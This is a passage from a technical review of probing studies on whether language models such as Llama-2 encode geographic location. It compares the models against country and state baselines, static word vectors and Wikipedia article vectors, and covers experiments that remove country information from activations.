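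This also makes the within-country correlations harder to interpret. Suppose a probe placed nearly every town perfectly and sent a few to the wrong continent, so that those few produced all of its within-country error. If their errors were unrelated to their true positions, the correlation would be:

√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09)) ≈ 0.55 for latitude, and √(0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09)) = 0.50 for longitude

Llama-2's correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 are well below these values, so it orders places within countries poorly even on this generous assumption. But this much error rules out a correlation of 1, so 0.35 is better than it looks.

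The typical error suggests that a minority of places account for much of the noise. On random splits, Llama-2's median error is 3 degrees of latitude and 8 degrees of longitude. The rough continent centres used earlier give the dataset's longitudes a standard deviation of about 80 degrees, so an R² of 0.89 implies a root-mean-square error of about 27 degrees. If the errors followed a bell curve, their median would be around 18 degrees rather than 8. Llama-2 places most names much more accurately than its R² implies and a few very badly. Measuring how well it orders the places it recognises would require the within-country correlation for those places alone.

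Training also makes the probe less sensitive to fine detail. Because so much of the variance is between countries, ridge regression favours weights that separate countries, even when those weights add noise within each country. When Barenholtz removed country information from the activations and trained new probes on the rest, the within-country correlations were higher. The 0.35 is therefore the result for one probe on Llama-2, and other probes can extract more from the activations.

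### Order inside continents

A map that puts Norway north of Denmark and Denmark north of Italy seems to contain detail about Europe. Barenholtz measured this kind of order within each continent by subtracting continent means instead of country means. The correlation for Llama-2's latitudes was 0.80, much higher than within countries and high enough to suggest a good map of each continent.

Inside continents, the country-mean predictor's correlation with true latitude was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for Llama-2. When a predictor outputs the mean of each group, its correlation with the truth is the square root of the share of variance that lies between the groups, so about 85% of the variance in latitude inside continents lies between countries. A model could easily reach 0.80 without any information about where places are within countries, even if it assigned some places to the wrong country.

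As with the world map, the probe could have supplied the order of the countries itself, so the 0.80 could come from either unordered labels or arranged regions.

### What fixed word vectors contain

The static embeddings reach a mean R² over latitude and longitude of 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText) on the test places that each covers. These scores are far below Llama-2-7B's 0.88. They are also no better than the 0.61 that Garg got from the spelling of the same names, so averaged word vectors are a rather weak measure of what text can reveal about location.

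They do show that part of the map needs no processing of context. Liétard and colleagues had already found a direct sign that Word2Vec groups cities by country. The cosine similarity between two cities' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries. In the language models they tested, the gap was much smaller (0.83 and 0.77 in the base version of BERT, 0.90 and 0.89 in GPT-2). The smaller gap doesn't mean these models hold less information about countries, because all their vectors point in similar directions, which leaves little room for a difference in cosine. A probe's predictions need not depend on whatever the vectors have in common.

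Barenholtz also checked whether GloVe contains anything that Llama-2 lacks, by joining each place's GloVe vector to its Llama-2 activation and training a probe on both. Adding GloVe left R² and the within-country correlation unchanged to two decimal places, so Llama-2's activations already contain whatever a linear probe can use from GloVe.

It's less clear why Llama-2 does so much better. It processes the whole name in context, but it also learned from about 2 trillion fragments of text, compared with 300 billion for Pythia and 6 billion for GloVe. Its activations also have 4,096 numbers, compared with GloVe's 300. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate these causes.

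### Vectors for places rather than words

Averaged word vectors mix up places with the same name. To avoid this, Barenholtz used vectors for Wikipedia articles. *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) describes software that learns a vector for every article as well as every word, so the Scottish and Australian Perths have separate vectors.

The software trains these vectors on three prediction tasks at once. It predicts the words near each word, the words around every link to an article, and the other articles that an article links to or that link to it. All three tasks use the same formula for the probability of a context c given an item i:

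P(c | i) = exp(vᵢ · u_c) / Σ exp(vᵢ · u)

Here vᵢ is the vector of the word or article, u_c is a second vector for the context, and the sum runs over all possible words or articles. Training raises the dot product between an article's vector and the vectors of the contexts it occurs with. Articles that share many contexts end up with similar vectors, and each vector is fixed after training.

Barenholtz matched 89% of the places to an article by title and compared all the representations on those places only. The article vectors reached an R² of 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, which scored 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90. On this measure, much of language models' advantage over averaged word vectors seems to come from identifying which place a name refers to.

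R² doesn't show how much less precise the article vectors are than Llama-2, however. Their median error was 2,448 kilometres, nearly the distance from Paris to Moscow, compared with 758 kilometres for Llama-2. The R² values imply that the article vectors' root-mean-square error is only about 40% larger than Llama-2's, but their median error is more than three times as large. The article vectors put most places in roughly the right part of the world but few close to the right spot. Llama-2 is much closer for the typical place, but a few large errors lower its R².

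The result is therefore weak evidence that fixed associations can do what Llama-2 does. An error of 758 kilometres also doesn't show that Llama-2 knows positions within countries. Guessing the centre of France for every place on the French mainland would never be off by more than about 600 kilometres, but in Brazil or Canada, guessing the centre would be off by more than 758 kilometres for many places.

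The article vectors also have advantages that a language model lacks. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas Llama-2 has to work out the place from its name. The vectors and the dataset both come from Wikipedia. The links between articles are also a more direct source of geography than ordinary text, since an article about a village will often link to its district and the villages nearby. These links affect what the vectors contain. When Yamada and colleagues left out the task of predicting linked articles, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of how related two topics are fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The software skips tables and information boxes, where articles usually list coordinates, so the vectors did not get the coordinates from there.

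Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof. Fixed associations attached to the right place are enough to produce most of the R², at least on the matched places, which are easier for every method. On the 695 test places without an article vector, Llama-2's R² was only about 0.70, and GloVe's fell to 0.34 for latitude and 0.28 for longitude.

### Removing country names from GloVe

If the geography in word vectors consisted of associations with country names, removing the directions that represent those names should destroy the map. Barenholtz tested this on GloVe by finding the 20 directions along which the vectors for 68 country names vary most, deleting those directions from the vector of every place, and training a new probe on the remaining 280 dimensions.

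Deleting any 20 directions could reduce accuracy somewhat, so Barenholtz repeated the procedure with 200 sets of random words, matched to the country names in number, frequency, rate of capitalization and vector length. Barenholtz also ran the same test on five other groups of words. The table shows how much R² fell from its starting values of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, with the average fall for the matched random words in brackets.

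| Words whose directions were deleted | Fall in R², latitude | Fall in R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

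Removing country names reduced accuracy the most, by about three times as much as removing random words for latitude and less than twice as much for longitude. Removing words for regions and continents, or for climate, reduced accuracy by more than chance only for latitude. Removing words such as "north" and "east" made no clear difference to either coordinate, so the geographic information in GloVe does not seem to depend on how often a place name appears near compass directions.

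Deleting the directions for the 68 country names still left R² at about 0.38 for latitude and 0.44 for longitude. This isn't strong evidence that GloVe encodes location separately from country. The vector for "Marseille" also reflects French surnames, football clubs and neighbouring towns, which identify France without the word "France", and the 68 names cover only some of the world's countries. The deletion therefore leaves much of the information about country membership in place. A better test would delete everything that predicts membership.

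The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, reported a much larger effect. Deleting six groups of words at once, which removed 105 of the 300 dimensions, cut GloVe's R² for the latitude of cities from 0.71 to 0.27, while deleting 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05. That version used 100 cities, although the revision gives the size of the earlier set as 272. The revision drops this analysis and relies on the full dataset of places. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the later one deletes each group separately and uses more carefully chosen random words. But the small effects in the later test give little support to the earlier claim that a few recognisable kinds of word carry most of the signal.

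### A baseline that starts with the right country

The country-mean predictor has an advantage over every model in these comparisons because it is given the true country. Llama-2 has to infer the country from a name, which may be obscure or shared by several places. The predictor's R² of 0.96 is therefore the most that country labels could achieve, and a model storing only those labels should be expected to score lower.

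How many mistakes would such a model need to make to match Llama-2's 0.88? Suppose it puts a fraction f of the places in a country picked at random from the rest of the dataset and all others at their true country's centroid. A random country gives a squared error of nearly twice the total variance, so for latitude:

1 − R² ≈ 0.04 + 1.92f

Setting this equal to 0.12 gives f ≈ 0.04. A model with no information about position inside countries would therefore match Llama-2's score if it identified the country of 96% of places and guessed at random for the rest. Confusing neighbours such as Austria and Germany adds much less error than a random guess, so the model could make many more mistakes of that kind and still match the score. Llama-2's R² is about what imperfect country labels would produce, although this doesn't show that Llama-2 encodes only the country.

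For a fairer baseline, researchers could train a classifier to predict a place's country from the same Llama-2 activations that the ordinary probe uses, then take that country's centroid as the predicted location. The baseline and the probe would then make many of the same mistakes about countries, so any advantage of the probe would be easier to attribute to position or to labels finer than country.

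The other limit is that Barenholtz tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and accepts that larger models may do more than coarse sorting. R² rises with model size, so a larger model could eventually exceed 0.97, which country labels alone cannot do on these places. Even for much larger models, the country may remain easier to identify than the exact place. When *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether models could match coordinates to places, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right country 96.8% of the time and the right city 23.0%.

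## Position within countries after country information is removed

Llama-2-7B's within-country correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 come from a probe trained to locate places worldwide. They could mean that the activations contain little information about position within countries, or that a worldwide probe reads it poorly. To find out, Barenholtz subtracted the country information from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe is useless for drawing a world map, with an R² of 0.01 or less, but it orders places within countries much better than the old one.

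### How the removal works

Barenholtz first removed everything in Llama-2's activations that static word embeddings could predict. The probe's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding. Removing the same share of variance along random directions barely changed R². Most of the information the probe uses to predict location is therefore also in the word embeddings. But Llama-2 and the embeddings both encode each place's country, so this test can't show whether they share any location information beyond that.

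The second removal targets the country itself. It starts from a one-hot code, a list with one entry per country that is 1 for the place's own country and 0 for all others. Ridge regression then predicts every number in the activation from this code. Since the code contains only the country, the best prediction for a French place is the average activation of the French places in the training set (or slightly less than that, because of the penalty). Barenholtz subtracted this prediction:

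remainder = a − ā

Subtracting the average activation for a country, ā, from the activation for a place in that country, a, leaves the remainder a − ā. For Marseille, the remainder is whatever distinguishes it from a typical French place. The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations.

Barenholtz calculated the averages from training places only, subtracted them from both training and test places, and fitted a new probe to the remainders. The table shows the within-country correlations and the results of two further removals.

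| What the probe reads | Llama-2-7B, latitude | Llama-2-7B, longitude | Pythia-2.8B, latitude | Pythia-2.8B, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Country removed | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Country and static word vectors removed | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

### How R² can vanish while the correlation rises

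After the subtraction, the average remainder for every country is close to zero. Because the new probe is linear, its average prediction for a country equals its prediction for that country's average remainder. It therefore puts the centre of every country, including France and Japan, at about the same point and can't account for any of the variance between countries.

It can still account for some of the variance inside them. The most this can add to R² is the square of the within-country correlation multiplied by the share of the total variance that lies inside countries, 1 − η²:

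latitude: 0.55² × 0.04 ≈ 0.012

longitude: 0.53² × 0.03 ≈ 0.008

The published R² values are 0.01 and 0.00. The second is a little below its maximum, as we would expect if the predictions are not perfectly scaled on new places. These values are consistent with the probe accounting for about 30% of the variation in latitude inside countries, because that is only about 1% of the variation in latitude worldwide.

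Predictions with a correlation of 0.55 are still far from precise. Their typical error is √(1 − 0.55²), or about 84%, of the error from guessing the centroid every time. In a country whose places have a north–south standard deviation of 400 kilometres, the typical error would fall from 400 kilometres to about 335.

### Why a world-trained probe misses some of the order

Subtracting country averages can't add information about where Lyon and Marseille are within France. For any given set of weights, it shifts the predictions for all French places by the same amount, which doesn't change the within-country correlation. The new probe's weights would therefore give the same 0.55 on the original activations. Information about the order of places within countries was already in those activations, and the subtraction only changed the weights that training produced.

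Those weights differ because a world-trained probe has two jobs. Writing w for its weights, measuring everything from the overall mean, and again using a bar for a country's average, it needs:

w·ā ≈ ȳ for every country, and w·(a − ā) ≈ y − ȳ for every place

The first condition is that countries are positioned correctly, and the second is that places are positioned correctly within their countries. Training favours the first because nearly all the variance lies between countries. Removing country information makes every ā roughly zero, so only the second condition affects the fit. Training a probe on a single country also avoids the conflict between the two conditions.

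How much this matters for Llama-2 depends on how consistently its activations represent countries, which Barenholtz did not measure. But even small inconsistencies would hide a lot of local order. Japan is about 125 degrees east of the dataset's mean longitude, which is roughly 12° E. Suppose a probe predicts Japan's longitude from a marker for Japan, and the marker is 10% weaker than average in one town's activation. The probe would place the town about 12 degrees too far west, while Japan's main islands span only about 16 degrees. Giving the marker a large weight would not improve the new probe's predictions, so the same inconsistency would barely affect them.

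Outright mistakes about the country, such as mistaking Perth in Scotland for Perth in Australia, would have a similar effect. These mistakes may be common, since jacob_drori found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct often named the wrong country.

The results for Pythia fit this explanation. Its country information is less reliable than Llama-2's, so removing the need to separate countries should help it more, and it does. Pythia's correlation for longitude quadruples, from 0.12 to 0.49, while Llama-2's a little more than doubles. Llama-2's lead on longitude shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04. Much of its apparent lead in ordering places within countries may therefore come from its more reliable country information.

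The procedure does not automatically raise correlations either. Barenholtz also applied it to the historical figures, removing information about the century in which each person died. For Llama-2, the correlation within centuries rose only from 0.12 to 0.13, so the activations seem to contain little information about when within a century a person died that a new probe could recover.

Barenholtz concludes that every representation orders places poorly within countries. This fairly describes the world-trained probes, but it understates how much information the activations contain about where places are within a country.

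Subtraction can remove too little or too much information, a limitation noted in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), which subtracts information about individual speech sounds from the representations of speech models. Removing too little is a minor concern here, because the near-zero R² shows that a linear probe can no longer recover where countries are. Removing too much is a bigger limitation. The average French activation includes any resemblance between France and Italy, so subtracting it deletes the arrangement of countries along with their labels. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Llama-2 has unordered labels or arranged regions at the level of countries, and only tests whether it encodes position within them.

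### How much of the remainder is in word vectors

Some of the order of places within countries could come from the words in their names. A lake with "Loch" in its name is probably in Scotland, and so in the north of the United Kingdom. Averaged word vectors can reflect this even though they don't take context into account.

To measure this part, Barenholtz subtracted country averages from the static word vectors too, leaving only the differences between places in the same country. Barenholtz then removed everything in Llama-2's remainders that these differences could predict and trained another probe on what was left. The correlations fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude.

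Deleting part of any representation might make a probe worse, so Barenholtz also removed random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance. This lowered the correlations by only 0.01. Removing country information lowered the correlation by 0.07 more than this for latitude (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13) and by 0.12 more for longitude (0.04 to 0.17).

The share of variance within countries that the probe explained fell from 30% to 21% for latitude and from 28% to 15% for longitude. So nearly a third of the latitude variance it had explained, and nearly half of the longitude variance, overlaps with averaged word vectors.

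The rest must come from something the averaged word vectors don't capture, at least not linearly. Llama-2 can process the words of a name together and draw on what it learned about that place, which need not involve a map. The Wikipedia article vectors, which are fixed but belong to the right place, also contain some order within countries. With ordinary world-trained probes, their correlation for latitude was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for Pythia and 0.36 for Llama-2 on the same places. Removing what the article vectors can predict would be a harder test for Llama-2 than removing what the averaged word vectors can predict.

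### Coordinates or states?

The remaining order within countries could reflect position, but it could also come from labels for states and provinces. Barenholtz removed only country information, so any information about whether an American town is in Oregon or Maine is still there.

This is a serious possibility because large countries dominate the pooled correlation. Each place contributes to the variance in proportion to its squared distance from its country's mean. If American places have a standard deviation of 15 degrees of longitude and British places 1.5, the average American place counts 100 times as much as the average British one. The United States, Canada, Russia, Brazil and Australia all have states, provinces or similar divisions that will appear very often in a language model's training data.

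It also takes very little to reach 0.55. Consider a wide country with places spread evenly from west to east, and a model that knows only whether each place is in the western or the eastern half. If it is always right, a predictor that outputs the middle of the correct half has a correlation of 0.87 with true longitude. If it is right a fraction q of the time, with errors spread evenly across the country, the correlation is:

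(2q − 1) × 0.87

This equals 0.55 when q is about 0.82, so a model could match Llama-2's result by picking the correct half of a country about four times out of five. State labels would be much finer than halves, so even quite unreliable ones would be enough.

Many of the names also give the state away, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. Leaving those names out would be a simple check.

A state-level baseline would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one for the world dataset. Barenholtz groups places only by country and continent. Gurnee and Tegmark's database query collected each place's country but not its state, so researchers would first have to use the coordinates and a boundary map to assign each place to a state. They could then repeat the removal with a one-hot code for states and provinces. If places within the same state were still in roughly the right order,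 state labels could not be the whole explanation.

Language models can identify the state or province of a location without being able to name the city. When *GPSBench* gave 14 models coordinates, they identified the correct province 26% to 73% of the time but the correct city only 1% to 23% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 61% on provinces and 13% on cities. There are far more cities to choose from, so the gap doesn't prove that the models lack finer information. Naming a place from its coordinates is also a different task from the one that probes test.

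A third possible explanation is climate, at least for latitude. Within most countries in the northern hemisphere, texts about places further north are more likely to mention snow, and a single set of weights could use this to predict latitude in all of them. But climate is unlikely to explain most of the result, because no comparable feature changes from west to east in every country, and Llama-2's correlation for longitude is nearly as high as for latitude.

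### Why predictions near a centroid do not prove a country code

On a decoded map, the predictions for a country sometimes form a tight cluster around its centre. A model that encodes only the country would produce such a cluster, but so would a model that also encodes noisy information about position within the country, because the best guess from a noisy signal lies closer to the average than the signal does.

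Psychologists have studied the same effect in human memory. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) asked people to report where they had seen a dot in a circle. Participants mentally divided the circle into quadrants and placed dots too close to a central point in each. In the paper's explanation, later known as the category adjustment model, people combine an imprecise memory of the exact location with knowledge of its category. This biases their answers towards the centre of the category but can make them more accurate overall.

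Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, give the formula for a version of this model that they applied to colours. For places in a country, it becomes:

best guess = W × signal + (1 − W) × centre, where W = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_n²)

σ_c is the standard deviation of places around the country's centre and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise in the signal. The formula assumes that both follow a bell curve.

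Suppose that σ_c is 400 kilometres and σ_n is 800. Then W is 160,000 / (160,000 + 640,000), or 0.2. For a place 500 kilometres north of the centre, the signal is correct on average, but the best guess is on average only 100 kilometres north. The guesses have a standard deviation of 160 kilometres, so about a quarter of them would fall south of the centre.

The table shows how this changes with the amount of noise. In this model, the correlation between best guesses and true positions is the square root of W.

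| Noise in the signal | W | Average guess for a place 500 km from the centre | Standard deviation of all guesses | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 0.80 | 400 km | 358 km | 0.89 |
| 400 km | 0.50 | 250 km | 283 km | 0.71 |
| 800 km | 0.20 | 100 km | 179 km | 0.45 |
| 1,600 km | 0.06 | 29 km | 97 km | 0.24 |
| Country label only | 0 | 0 km | 0 km | 0 |

With 1,600 kilometres of noise, the guesses would look almost like a single point on a world map, but some information about position would still show up in the within-country correlation.

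For language models, the shrinkage can come from the probe. Training a probe to minimise squared error pushes it towards the best guess, so its predictions can cluster even if the activations contain an unbiased signal. Llama-2-7B's world-trained predictions are instead too spread out within countries, probably because of the errors about countries described above.

Other mechanisms can also pull estimates towards a centre. Sampaio and Wang (2018) describe one in which people start from an unbiased estimate and cut off whatever falls outside the category. Someone who knows that a town is in France would rule out locations in the sea or in Spain, which moves estimates inwards mostly near the borders. A linear probe cannot do this, although a model answering in words might. Researchers also disagree about how to explain the human evidence, and *Central tendency biases must be accounted for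 to consistently capture Bayesian cue combination in continuous response data* notes that some attribute the bias to whatever people saw most recently. The statistical point about noisy signals does not depend on which explanation of the human bias is correct.

The category adjustment model also suggests a test. Cibelli and colleagues had 20 English speakers reproduce shades between green and blue, either with the original in view or about a second after it disappeared. The bias was larger when they worked from memory, as the category adjustment model predicts for a noisier signal. If a language model encodes noisy positions, a probe's estimates for famous places should shrink less toward the country's centroid than its estimates for obscure ones, provided the probe can account for how reliable each signal is. An ordinary linear probe applies the same weights to every place, so researchers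 would need to fit separate probes for famous and obscure places. If the language model encodes only the country, the estimates for both groups would stay at the centroid.

A similar comparison could help with the question about states. A noisy position signal, with noise about one and a half times as large as a country's spread, gives a correlation of 0.55, the same as the unreliable label for the western or eastern half. But the average predictions from noisy positions would move steadily eastwards as the true longitude increases, while those from labels would stay level within each half and jump at the boundary.

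## Maps of a single country or city: the United States, New York and France

A simpler way to stop country labels from helping a probe is to train and test it on places in one country. If every place is American, a marker for the United States has the same value for all of them and can't explain any difference in longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark built one such dataset for the United States and another for New York City. Later studies have covered places within France, Italy and the United Kingdom.

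### The United States

The American dataset has 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. It combines the American structures and natural features from the world dataset with colleges, cities, counties and ZIP codes (postal areas). Many American places share a name, including 31 counties called Washington. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a duplicated city or county name only if one place had at least twice the population of the next largest.

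They trained new probes on these places, then repeated the left-out-country test with states.

| Llama-2 model | R² | Proximity error, state in the training data | Proximity error, state left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.799 | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| 13B | 0.825 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| 70B | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |

These R² values are lower than those for the world map but more informative, because none of the score can come from knowing the country. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation between predictions and true values, so an R² of 0.799 means the correlation is at least about 0.89. The world-trained probe on the same 7B model had within-country correlations of only 0.35 and 0.23.

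Much of the difference arises because the probe trained on the whole world used its weights mostly to separate countries, whereas the probe trained on American places can use them to separate Oregon from Maine.

Even after Barenholtz removed country information, the correlations reached only 0.55 and 0.53. That probe had to use the same weights for every country, and whatever separates Oregon from Maine may not help separate Brittany from Alsace. If Llama-2 had a single direction for "further west within its country", the same weights would work everywhere. The gap between this probe and the American one is therefore evidence that the model encodes much of this order separately for each country, as state and province labels would. The evidence is weak because the American probe also had far more American examples to learn from.

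### States in place of countries

State labels alone could produce the American map, just as country labels alone could produce the world map, so the baseline to beat is one that predicts the average location of each place's state. Barenholtz did not analyse the American places, and nobody else appears to have published this baseline.

A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose that places have a standard deviation of 5 degrees of latitude and 13 of longitude across the country, and 1.3 and 1.7 degrees within a typical state. The state-mean predictor's R² would then be:

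latitude: 1 − (1.3 / 5)² ≈ 0.93

longitude: 1 − (1.7 / 13)² ≈ 0.98

Both are well above the 70B model's 0.864. A model that encoded only which state each place is in, and got some of those states wrong, could match the published score.

Some place names contain the state, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does in the world dataset, so the model wouldn't need to have learned which state those places are in. ZIP codes also indicate the region if the model sees the digits, since the first digit runs from 0 in New England to 9 on the Pacific coast.

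On the American entries, Garg's spelling predictor reached an R² of 0.46, and the Llama-2 probes explained 63% (7B) to 75% (70B) of the remaining variance. The models clearly encode information that spelling doesn't provide, but it could be just which state a place is in when the name doesn't reveal that.

Leaving out whole states is a better test, because the probe then can't learn to associate the word "Iowa" with coordinates. The 70B model's error rose by about 55%, from 0.121 to 0.188, whereas leaving out countries more than doubled the error. As with countries, the predicted centres of left-out states were generally in the right direction from the mean of the training data but in the wrong place.

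The comparison with a random score of 0.5 again makes the models' results look stronger than they are, because a probe that always guessed the middle of the country would also score below 0.5, though probably not as low as 0.188.

The 70B model is clearly better than the 7B model when the probe is trained on other places in the same state (0.121 against 0.144), but the two are almost equal when the whole state is left out (0.188 and 0.192). Better recognition of states would produce this pattern. If the larger model had a finer map of the whole country, it should have kept some of its advantage in the left-out states.

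These results are hard to explain with unordered state labels alone. They could also arise if neighbouring states had similar markers, or if state labels were nested inside regional labels such as "Midwest" and "New England". Neither arrangement would let the probe work out whether Dubuque is east of Des Moines, since both are in Iowa. Measuring the American probe's correlation within each state would help to show whether the model encodes location at that scale, ideally using places whose names don't mention a county or state.

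### New York: obscure names or no map?

The New York dataset contains 19,838 places that the city government tracks, including schools, places of worship, stations, bridges and public housing. Some belong to a larger complex, such as a university or an airport. Gurnee and Tegmark kept each complex entirely in the training data or the test data, so that a probe could not use one university building to locate another. When they tested probes on areas left out of training, they left out boroughs instead of states.

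| Llama-2 model | R² | Proximity error, borough in the training data | Proximity error, borough left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| 13B | 0.237 | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| 70B | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

When a borough was left out, even the largest model scored close to 0.5, the random score. Nonlinear probes did slightly worse than linear ones, so there is no sign of a map that a linear probe can't detect.

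Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores because most of the places are obscure. For the world dataset, they dropped places whose Wikipedia articles attracted few readers, but they describe no such filter for New York. A language model's training data may contain almost nothing about a given housing block or primary school. If so, the low R² is weak evidence about how the model arranges the parts of the city that its training data does cover.

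Going from 13B to 70B raised R² by 0.12 in New York, compared with 0.04 for the United States and less than 0.02 for the world, which fits this explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could form detailed spatial models of cities. Ambiguous names don't seem to be the main problem, since telling the model that a place such as "City Hall" is in New York made little difference.

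But obscurity does not so easily explain the higher error in left-out boroughs. The names are equally obscure whether or not their borough is in the training data, yet leaving the borough out raises the 70B model's error from 0.262 to 0.433. What the probe learned from four boroughs was of little use in the fifth. The probe transferred better between types of place, with the 70B model's error rising only from 0.266 to 0.322 when Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type at a time. Labels for boroughs or neighbourhoods would produce this pattern, because they apply equally to a school and a church but would not help the probe in a borough missing from its training data.

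Those labels may come straight from the text. Garg's spelling predictor reached an R² of 0.33 on the New York names, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The 7B model's score is below that interval, and the 70B model's is inside it. Many names contain a borough or a number, and some numbers indicate position quite precisely. Street numbers in Manhattan increase towards the north, so "West 125th Street" in a name partly indicates the place's latitude. The 70B model could therefore score higher than the 7B model because it uses such clues better rather than because it knows the city better.

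The New York experiment gives no good evidence of a city map in any Llama-2 model, but it is a poor test of whether one exists. If the probe mostly relies on borough names in the text, it would fail on a borough left out of its training data even if the model had an accurate map of a few hundred famous landmarks. A fairer test would use only well-known places whose names don't mention a borough or a street number.

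Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can encode a precise map of a city. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout of one network's features for street intersections in Manhattan predicted both coordinates with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network of the same design.

More recent language models have not clearly done better on cities, although the evidence comes from a different task. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models coordinates in Los Angeles or London and asked them to describe the location. They compared the answers with Airbnb hosts' descriptions of the same spots, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. In Los Angeles, all three models scored below a baseline that picked a random host's description.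 In London, only one beat the baseline. They also clustered the untuned models' activations and plotted the clusters on a map of each city, where they were scattered almost at random.

The random baseline has an advantage because its descriptions are written in the style of an Airbnb host. A model might also know a neighbourhood by name but not recognise its coordinates. After training on part of each city, the models described the withheld areas better than a baseline that reused descriptions of the four nearest training locations, unless the researchers had replaced the coordinates with arbitrary grid numbers. So these models can learn how descriptions vary across a city, but they showed little sign of having learned this from ordinary text.

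### France with a hundred training towns

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, used the 1,000 most populous communes (municipalities) in mainland France and Corsica. They trained each probe on 100 communes and tested it on the other 900.

This test is harder than the American one because it uses so few training places. France has 96 departments in Europe, so the probe trains on about one commune per department and cannot reliably learn where each department is. To do well on the other 900 communes, it needs features that vary across larger areas. But France has 13 larger regions, such as Brittany and Normandy, and 100 examples may be enough to learn where most of those are.

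The study covered 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Decoupes and Guille took the activation at the last fragment of each name in the final layer and measured errors in kilometres. Several factors affected the probes:

- **Size.** Errors tended to fall as models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.
- **Prompt.** Errors were much smaller when the name appeared in a question such as "Where is the city of La Rochelle?" than when it appeared alone. Asking for coordinates worked best overall, particularly in French.
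- **Quantization.** This technique saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. Cutting them from 16 bits to 4 made the probes worse every time. Models with 70 or 72 billion parameters at 4 bits did no better than models with 7 or 14 billion at 16 bits, and sometimes did worse.
- **Instruction tuning.** Further training to follow instructions made the probes worse for Llama models but made little difference for most Mistral and Qwen models.

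The effect of the prompt contrasts with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that asking for a place's coordinates hardly changed the result. The choice of layer may explain the difference. A model's final layer is mainly used to predict the next word, so it may contain much more about location when the prompt asks for coordinates. Middle layers seem to contain that information whether or not the prompt asks for it. The effect of quantization matters for any comparison between small and large models, because a compressed large model may appear to encode less geography than it learned.

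Decoupes and Guille also asked the models to state the coordinates. The best model, Mistral-Small-24B-Base, was off by 87 kilometres on average. They did not compare this with a centroid baseline, which guesses the communes' average position every time and so requires only knowing that a town is in France. The largest communes are concentrated around Paris, with most of the rest spread across the country, so this baseline would probably have a mean error of about 300 kilometres. The best model must therefore encode a good deal about where places are within France.

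A second baseline would place each commune at the centroid of whichever of the 13 regions contains it. The mean error could well be below 100 kilometres, since the Paris region is small and contains perhaps a quarter of the communes.

An average error of 87 kilometres therefore rules out a model that encodes only each place's country, but not one that encodes only its region. The same baselines would help interpret the probes' errors.

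Some of the worst answers are better evidence that models encode position than the average error is. Certain Mistral and Llama models left the minus sign off western longitudes, which moved towns the same distance east of the Greenwich meridian as they really are west of it. Brest, at about 4.5° W, would be placed at 4.5° E, roughly 660 kilometres too far east. Decoupes and Guille found that the towns nearest the tip of Brittany moved furthest. A model that encoded only the country could not produce this pattern, which depends on how far west each town is. A label for Brittany would give all Breton towns about the same error. The way the researchers extracted the numbers could explain some of the missing signs, because models sometimes mark western longitudes with a "W" instead. In those cases the models' answers would have been right, which would strengthen the evidence for position.

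### Which activations vary across a map

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, did without a probe and instead checked whether individual neurons (single numbers in the activation) have similar values for neighbouring places. They used Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial autocorrelation:

I = (n / W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

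xᵢ is the neuron's value for place i, and x̄ is its mean over all n places. In the simplest version, the weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. A result near 0 means neighbours are no more alike than other pairs, and a result near 1 means they are very similar.

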